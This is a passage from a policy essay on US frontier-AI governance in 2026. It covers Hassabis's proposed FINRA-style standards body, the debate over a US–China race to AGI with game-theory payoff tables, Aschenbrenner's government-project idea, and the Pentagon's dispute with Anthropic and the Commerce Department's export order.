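In April 2026 Hassabis still said that the people who make AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." Three months later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the United States take the lead by setting up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for and must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

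The plan has these steps:

1. The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whether it is open or closed and wherever it comes from. Other models, for example from start-ups or universities, are exempt.
2. Labs voluntarily hand over such models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, for attempts to get around safety guardrails and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
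4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger grows, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis proposed a watchdog funded mostly by industry, with a majority of independent members on its board. He wanted it to start work before the end of the year and had already briefed the Trump administration, other labs and European officials. In June, the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

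The framework is far more practical than his earlier proposals, and Washington can use its main power, control over access to the American market, without anyone else's agreement. It also has gaps. Models are tested just before release, so a lab could use a new one internally for months, including to build the next one, before outsiders saw it. Hassabis lists systems that improve themselves among the risks ahead. A Chinese lab that did not want American customers could ignore the body, and one that published its weights online would not need permission. American companies might then have to stop using the model, but everyone else could continue.

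Hassabis called the American body a "strong starting point" for shared international standards and hoped it would spur other countries to reach a consensus, but he did not say how. He mentioned neither China nor CERN in the essay, and he justified American leadership by the country's economic and technical standing, without repeating the February 2025 argument about democratic values. That wording makes it easier for China to join later. But a Chinese company would first have to give its best unreleased model to an American organisation that works with the US government's national laboratories. Google would surely refuse to do the same for a Chinese standards body. An international version would need some arrangement that neither government controlled, which brings back the problems of the IAEA.

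Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk had publicly praised the plan, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". By then Altman was promoting a US-led IAEA for AI, while Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the start. Critics worried about regulatory capture, with the largest companies shaping rules that keep smaller ones out. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly addresses this, but it does not help a small company that builds a strong one. The body would also initially consult the frontier labs about the tests they would have to pass.

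### A standards body without the government

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after the essay, predicted that industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, but they did not. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that originated in Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

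Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, and the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. The planned body would set standards for testing models, reporting accidents and certifying auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself, and they did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

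| Hassabis's plan in early 2025 | His essay of July 2026 | The labs' plan of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared laboratory for the last steps to AGI | No laboratory | No laboratory |
| International monitor for unsafe projects | American body that tests models, under federal oversight | Body run by industry, with no government oversight and no announced powers of enforcement |
| Wider body to decide on use | General appeal to "every part of society" | Not included |

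Only outside testing remained of the original three parts, and it applied to companies instead of countries. The loss of federal oversight matters because that oversight would have made FINRA a good model. Stockbrokers obey FINRA because the law requires them to join and a government agency oversees it, but a lab could leave a voluntary body when a test became inconvenient. The coordinated slowdown, the part of the framework closest to the pause Hassabis had supported at Davos, would be especially hard to carry out without the government because competitors who agree to slow down may also break American competition law.

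## Whether the United States and China were racing to AGI

Altman, Amodei, Lehane and Wang all wrote as if the United States and China were already competing for the same goal. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races to AGI if its main aim in developing AI is to get there before anyone else. By that definition, a government can compete for better AI for its factories and army without racing to AGI.

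The race story combines four claims, and someone can accept some of them and reject the others:

- China's government is trying to build AGI first.
- Chinese AI companies are trying to build AGI first.
- Whoever builds AGI first will gain lasting power over everyone else.
- China would not agree to slow down.

### What Beijing says it wants

China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy, most urgently to support growth and cope with demographic change, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). In the Five-Year Plan it released in March 2026, China mentions general AI but promises only to "explore development paths" for it.

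The State Council's 2017 plan set a modest target for the size of China's AI industry, even though it aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* compares that target, about $190 billion in today's money, with a market forecast for 2030 of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. A government that expected machines to do most human work by 2030 would have set a far higher target.

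Official Chinese statements are weak evidence for or against the idea that China was racing to AGI, because the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose AI". In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the term when it told officials to attach importance to developing the technology. The Politburo may have meant a machine that could replace scientists, or just a chatbot that is useful in many industries.

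Spending is a better guide to whether China was racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that there were no signs of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. According to Transformer, Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI by scaling would need. The state does spend a lot on AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics. But a state bank's financing of robots is industrial policy, which China also has for cars and batteries.

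Beijing could be hiding an AGI project, as Washington hid the original Manhattan Project, but hiding one would be hard because it would need a large share of the advanced chips that Chinese companies already complain they cannot get.

The American government was not clearly racing to AGI either. Transformer reports that the Biden administration came close, because some officials believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Trump's advisers were divided. Sriram Krishnan said the belief that AGI was near was harmful and had already been disproved, and David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) notes that the recommendation had not yet had much influence on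 American military or industrial policy.

### What Chinese labs want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, named AGI as the company's goal in interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves in 2023 and 2024. In the second, he guessed that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would come within our lifetimes. He also said that the real gap between China and America was between imitation and originality, and that China could not remain a follower forever.

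Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted this remark in a debate as evidence that chip controls work.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI the company's primary objective in early 2025, and that September he described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but still concludes that China does not appear to be racing towards it.

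Transformer plays down these ambitions because Chinese labs spend much less than American ones. It compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese lab Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Still, Alibaba's planned spending per year was only about a seventh of what OpenAI and its partners intended to spend per year on Stargate.

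Low spending can also reflect a shortage of chips and capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scaling would make little sense for labs with less of both. If that is why Chinese labs are holding back, they could stop doing so when they get more chips. This explanation supports Amodei's case for export controls better than it supports the idea that Chinese labs don't care about AGI.

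Some Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by another route. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. American observers who look only for giant training runs could therefore mistake a Chinese AGI project for ordinary robotics.

### Who told the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that the account of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In his view, the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Many people who warn about China also stand to gain from doing so, through investment, looser rules or political influence.

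Transformer's history of the race narrative, which draws on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives many examples of people citing competition with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". Defence contractors made similar arguments when asking for a bigger military AI budget.

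But the Americans' fears had some basis. Transformer itself traces them to China's 2017 plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "almost entirely" also describes the years before Wu's speech about superintelligence better than the time since.

Other writers think the two countries are racing. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions whether there is a finish line but calls the competition with China real. The dispute is partly about what counts as a race. The two governments compete over chips, exports and military AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that this will continue. That competition does not necessarily mean that either government is organising its policy around reaching AGI first.

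### Whether the winner would stay on top

Amodei hoped that a temporary lead could become a durable one. In the strongest version of this idea, the lead would grow until the leader's government could invent weapons that disarmed everyone else. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine". They quote an early version from a document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". There is still a little time for this prediction to come true, but it looks doubtful after a Chinese open-weight model reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026.

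Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that being first may matter less than being far ahead. In their example, a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but there may be no single level at which a country suddenly dominates a rival one level behind. A large gap would be hard to keep because rivals can steal models. They put the leading labs' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where only the highest level reliably stops a determined major state.

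America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either, as an article for the Lowy Institute observes. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is less dismissive of a lasting AI lead than the title of his paper suggests. He denies that China is racing for one, but Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI will at some stage allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

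*China won't win the AI race* points out that people who expect only gradual economic and military gains, rather than lasting dominance, may see even more reason to race. However, a country that falls behind gradually has time to notice and catch up, so it can be more careful than one that expects to lose everything at once.

### Whether China would slow down

China has shown some interest in cooperating on the risks of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2025 Chinese experts, with their government's support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host there.

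None of this commits China to building less capable models, since a government can sincerely support safety tests and still refuse a limit on training. The proposed organisation would also help poorer countries use AI and give China more say over international standards, so Beijing could want it for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Washington has not offered China a mutual slowdown, so nobody has seriously tested whether China would accept one. The international network of safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Transformer. The two governments were then considering official talks on AI, with Bessent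 leading the American side. The claim that China would refuse to slow down is a guess, perhaps a good one, and so far there is at least as much public evidence of reluctance in Washington as in Beijing.

### The academic case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to persuade people who accept most of the race story. They start from the usual game-theory model of two countries, in which racing is always each country's best choice, and change its payoffs in three steps.

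1. A race leaves less time for safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A race also makes it harder to stop when a test reveals a danger. They cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.
2. The winner may not gain lasting dominance, so they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.
3. Cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and might also make war less likely. They raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5.

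With the final numbers (holding back while the rival races still earns 0), a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. But this result depends almost entirely on the last step. After the first two, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. A supporter of racing could therefore agree that races are dangerous and dominance is doubtful, and still want to race, unless the two countries can make cooperation work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest inspections and penalties for this, though they admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to.

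*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence would bring about the disasters its supporters hope to avoid by winning. If superintelligence would let America dominate the world, as they assume, China has a strong reason to attack before America finishes it. Whoever controlled it in America could also use it to overthrow the country's democracy, and a hurried project is more likely to lose control of its AI.

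The best reply is that the danger of an attack depends on what China's leaders believe about AI. If they think of it as being like electricity, they will not risk nuclear war over an American datacenter. Rendall and colleagues concede that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. The evidence that China is not racing therefore weakens one of the main arguments against an American race. But relying on Chinese leaders' current view is risky, because they could change their minds quickly if American models began to improve themselves, and they would then have little time to negotiate.

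Rendall and colleagues consider three dangers together: America could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Their most practical proposal is that each country share what it learns about AI safety, even without a treaty, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

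The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI obey its owner usually makes it more useful too, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. For example, training models on human feedback helps to control them, and it also made ChatGPT possible. Methods for testing models for deception would be safer to share.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the strongest argument on the other side in June 2024. He wanted the United States to have a large lead partly so that it could use some of that time for safety during the most dangerous period. Amodei defended export controls on the same grounds. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would neither attack nor catch up, and that Washington would use the time for safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. Their last point is a good reason to distrust this administration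 with a lead, but a more careful government could still use one to improve safety.

By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite Kreps, among others, for the possibility that AGI would be less prone to the emotions and errors that lead people into wars. They reply that a race would first create more uncertainty about who is ahead, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles. That period could be dangerous for both countries even if Kreps is right about the long run.

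### How the best choice depends on the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race, but do not separately work out what happens as AGI becomes harder to control. In an example with invented numbers, each government values the outcomes as follows: 100 if it builds AGI first and controls it, 70 if neither country races, 20 if its rival builds AGI and controls it, and 0 if the winner loses control. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. The table shows America's average payoffs, and China's are symmetrical.

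| Chance that the winner loses control | Only America races | Neither races | Both race | Only China races | America's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 70 | 54 | 18 | Race, whatever China does |
| 30% | 70 | 70 | 42 | 14 | Race, unless China is certain to hold back (then a tie) |
| 50% | 50 | 70 | 30 | 10 | Hold back if China is more than 50% likely to |
| 80% | 20 | 70 | 12 | 4 | Hold back if China is more than about 14% likely to |

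When humans are likely to be able to control AGI, the United States and China each race, even though both would be better off if neither did. When control is doubtful, neither country wants to race alone, so avoiding a race depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back.

If China is certain to race, the United States does better in every case by racing too, unless the race itself makes losing control of AGI much more likely, as Tegmark feared. So it matters a great deal whether China is really set on racing.

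The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose America puts it at 10% and China at 80%. America will then race whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, which it values at 70 points, but once it realises that America will race anyway, it should race too, because it expects 12 points from racing and only 4 from holding back. The government that is less worried about the risk in effect decides for both, so convincing the American government that AGI is hard to control could do more to prevent this race than any promise from China.

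### Whether talk of a race could start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) studied the dangers of the race story as well as of an actual race. Belief in a race could cause one if American leaders spend and restrict trade because they think China is racing, and Chinese leaders then conclude that they have to respond. In June 2026 a group of British experts repeated the warning in essays for a Cambridge University project. Computer Weekly summarised the essays in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

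The "missile gap" is a useful precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States still built about a thousand, and the Soviet Union then built a huge force of its own. The false warnings were only part of the cause of the Soviet buildup, because Soviet leaders had other reasons, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

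There is some evidence of a similar reaction in China. *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a study of Chinese scholarly writing, finds that American success in AI has become a main source of anxiety among Chinese strategists and has sped up ambitious Chinese plans. But these strategists were reacting to American achievements, and they might have been just as anxious if no American had spoken of a race. Chip controls probably alarmed Beijing more than any op-ed did. The story of a race matters most if it persuades American officials to adopt policies like chip controls.

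Describing AI development as a race may weaken the people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at the meeting remarked that this made it very hard for advocates of safety guardrails in China.

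In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed several signs that a race to AGI had not begun: governments invested little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies still published many of their best models. Some of these signs have weakened. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and the United States restricted Chinese access to overseas datacenters in November 2026. But Chinese labs still give away models that a government in an all-out race would surely keep secret.

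Few experiments have tested how the race story affects the public. The closest is a survey of 2,000 Americans that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, ran in 2018. They told everyone that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then showed some people one of three messages: that America should stay ahead, that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that AI should serve all of humanity. The messages did little to change people's support for military AI or for cooperation with China. But since everyone had read about an arms race, the survey could not measure the effect of the race story. No experiment appears to have tested whether the story reduces support for regulating AI companies.

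### What the charge of self-interest can show

Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that AI companies and defence contractors both profit from exaggerating AGI. The companies attract investment, and the contractors can sell expensive weapons by pointing to a possible Chinese or Russian victory. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on that forecast.

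Lindsay applies the charge so widely that it can explain almost anything a company says. By this reasoning, promises of paradise and warnings of disaster both help to sell AI, and a company opposes regulation to save money or supports it to keep out smaller rivals. Because the charge fits every statement equally well, we cannot use it to tell which statements are true.

The charge is more informative when someone's message changes along with their interests. Transformer notes that Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square in 2016, when Facebook hoped to enter the Chinese market. What Facebook wanted from China had changed much more than China itself by 2018, when the company faced new regulation at home and Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors.

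Anthropic says that America must stay ahead and should therefore deny China chips, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. At least one of them is wrong about the policy, and Nvidia earns money from the one it prefers. Amodei's warnings about China are harder to dismiss as commercially motivated, because he kept making them in September 2026 while asking his own industry to slow down.

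The critics also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funded CSET and RAND under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Transformer says CSET and RAND are among the organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's approach to China. It was therefore criticising ideas that its funder had helped to spread, which is a good reason not to judge arguments by their funding.

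As early as 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman's interest in the funding was a reason to ask for evidence, but the claim fails because no such project has come to light.

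## What each framing asked of the state, and what the state did

Each lab head asked the state to do several things. The table compares their requests from 2024 and 2025, before several of them turned to regulation in 2026. It also includes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who never ran a lab, because he expected a larger role for the state than any of the lab heads did.

| | Funder of infrastructure | Customer | Gatekeeper of chips | Leader of allies | Regulator of labs | Negotiator with rivals |
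|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and OpenAI | Tax credits, loans, faster permits | Faster approval, classified models | Clear rules, then tighter ones, then doubts | Coalition that uses American AI | Voluntary tests in return for relief from state laws | Dialogue with China in 2024, little in 2025 |
| Amodei | Not a main request | AI for military superiority | Main request | Entente of democracies | Nothing binding in the main essays | Only from a position of strength |
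| Zuckerberg | Not in his 2024 letter | Llama for the armed forces | Not in his letter | Work with allies on open models | No limits on open models | Not in his letter |
| Wang | Outspend China, cheap energy | All agencies, with data ready for AI | Not in his letter to Trump | Not in his letter to Trump | Tests from the standards institute | Deterrence, in the paper of March 2025 |
| Hassabis | Shared laboratory | Accepted by February 2025 | Not a request | "Democracies should lead" | International monitor | Main request |
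| Aschenbrenner | Power and chips worth trillions of dollars | Partner in a joint project | Secrets and datacenters out of rivals' reach | Coalition of democracies | Takes charge of the work | Offer to China once America has clearly won |

Many of these requests would have cost the government money and the labs nothing. The monitor Hassabis proposed was the only idea from a lab head that might have given outsiders real authority over a lab, and he left its powers vague. Aschenbrenner was the only one of the six to consider at length whether a government would want to control the technology as well as pay for it.

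### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a month before Altman's op-ed. OpenAI had fired him that spring, and he had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He extrapolated from recent gains in computing power and algorithms and found it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought officials would grasp the military consequences once they saw such systems, and expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

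In the project he imagined, the leading labs would join more or less voluntarily, which was not quite nationalisation. Their relationship with the government might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The core researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would help pay for chips and power plants, and allied democracies would take part. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence.

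Aschenbrenner gave three main reasons for a government-led AGI project. He argued that a start-up could not protect its secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that a single project with a safe lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment, while competing companies could not. He also argued that private executives should not control a force that might be able to overthrow the government, whereas the armed forces were at least subject to a chain of command, courts and a constitution.

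The last reason is awkward for the lab heads. Amodei also thought that AI would decide which countries dominate, but he assumed that companies would keep running it. Aschenbrenner's conclusion follows more naturally from that premise. However, the checks Aschenbrenner relied on depend partly on soldiers who can refuse orders, and Amodei later warned that AI could replace those soldiers.

By December 2026 there was no such project, though Aschenbrenner's dates had not yet passed.

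### The Manhattan Project recommendation and the AI Action Plan

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI the first recommendation in its annual report to Congress. It called for long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and datacenter companies, and the highest defence priority rating for the equipment they needed. The proposal shared a name with Aschenbrenner's project but was closer to OpenAI's requests, since the companies would have received the money and kept the technology. None of the lab heads had asked for a government race to AGI, and Wang argued against one four months later. Congress has not created the programme.

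The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had much more practical effect. It contained more than 90 measures under three headings: faster innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It treated AI as an industry in which America had to win customers. It did not set a date for AGI or propose a state project to build it.

OpenAI got the most from the plan, which called for faster permits for datacenters and power plants and for exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies. The plan also matched Zuckerberg's framing by encouraging open models, on the ground that they could become global standards. Wang got more testing by the government's standards institute and better federal data. For Amodei, the plan proposed tracking exported chips and closing gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment, but the administration had agreed that same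 month to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again. Hassabis got almost nothing, since the plan treated international bodies mainly as places to resist Chinese influence and burdensome rules.

The plan also disappointed OpenAI on copyright and state laws. It did not address copyright, although Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article a model learned from. It could only tell agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

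### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

In early 2026 the government came into conflict with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, and Claude was running on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

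Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from a later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Officials had threatened either to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act of 1950 or to exclude the company as a danger to the military's supply chain. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* called it ridiculous to describe Claude as both a threat and a necessity. Both descriptions can be true, because a military is most exposed to an unreliable supplier when it cannot do without that supplier. But the remedies conflict, since forcing supply would have put more Claude into military systems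 and exclusion would have removed it.

On the 27th Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) recounts that within hours OpenAI had a deal to supply classified systems. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. He used two laws, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts.

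In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic and rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). In August she ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds, MeriTalk reported. Fortune (2026) quoted her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'".

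Anthropic lost in Washington, where an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions about regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case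 Next?*, thought the full court likely to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

This dispute partly fits the framing of the state as a customer. A customer can insist on its terms and go elsewhere, but most customers cannot also tell their other suppliers to stop using the rejected product. The dispute was most surprising in light of Amodei's entente, which depended on close cooperation between democratic governments and AI companies. In January he had published the limits he wanted democracies to observe, and a month later the US government was punishing his company for insisting on two of them. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to assert control by bringing the labs in rather than driving one out.

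### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Later in June the department allowed Anthropic to release the models to selected partners.

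Anthropic said officials were worried about ways around the models' safeguards, but that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported that some people suspected the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, and called the order a remarkable contrast with the administration's previously hands-off approach. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* noted that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, appears to have reported one of the weaknesses. That is another possible explanation for the order, since a warning from a friendly company would have been hard to dismiss as politics.

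The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil can count as exporting it, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's code or weights. The department's best argument would be that the answers alone are enough for distillation, which Anthropic had often warned about. But the export regulations do not treat the finished version of an ordinary program as released technology, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded it.

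The order partly resembled Altman's 2024 request for rules on which chips, code and data were too sensitive to export. It also extended Amodei's argument about chips to AI models. But Amodei wanted democracies to share AI with one another, while the order placed the same restrictions on a British hospital as on the Chinese army. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so most of the lawful customers who lost access abroad must have been in other countries, including America's allies.

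This also weakened OpenAI's framing, because foreign governments that had been urged for a year to build on "democratic AI" now knew that Washington could withdraw it overnight. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at launch to partners vetted by the government, and released it to the public only after tests and negotiations with the Commerce Department, Axios reported. In 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Three years later, OpenAI was in effect negotiating for a licence, but there was no such agency, no published tests and no right of appeal.

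### Whether the essays shaped policy

Similarities between the Action Plan and OpenAI's submission do not show that OpenAI wrote the policy. The administration received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, and many of them probably asked for power plants and faster permits. If there was a 90% chance that officials would have called for faster permits without OpenAI's submission, then finding them in the plan is hardly any evidence of OpenAI's influence. An unusual request would be much stronger evidence, such as OpenAI's proposal for a quicker security review for companies with a model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking, but the plan did not include it.

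No record has come to light of officials giving an essay from 2024 or 2025 as their reason for a policy, or changing their minds soon after reading one. Either would be better evidence that the essays influenced policy. The timing also counts against a large effect on chip policy, because the government began its controls in October 2022, two years before Amodei proposed the entente. His later campaign against chip sales to China did not stop the administration from approving H200 sales there.

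Ideas may also have travelled in the other direction. Amodei thanked Jason Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for comments on his June 2026 essay. Both had helped write the 2024 paper on "democratic advantage" in AI, and Matheny had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House before he went to RAND. An essay like this can resemble official policy because its author and officials have been talking to the same people for years.

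Hassabis is the clearest case of a lab head with access to officials. He told Axios that the administration's feedback on his proposed standards body was "very positive", but the draft executive order stalled before it was signed.

The administration seems to have responded most strongly to a product, an Anthropic model that proved able to find dangerous flaws in important software. Axios described the administration's approach as laissez-faire until this "Mythos scare". Amodei wrote that it had been hard to convince policymakers while AI looked like just another consumer app, and that evidence of its power had become undeniable only in the previous few months.

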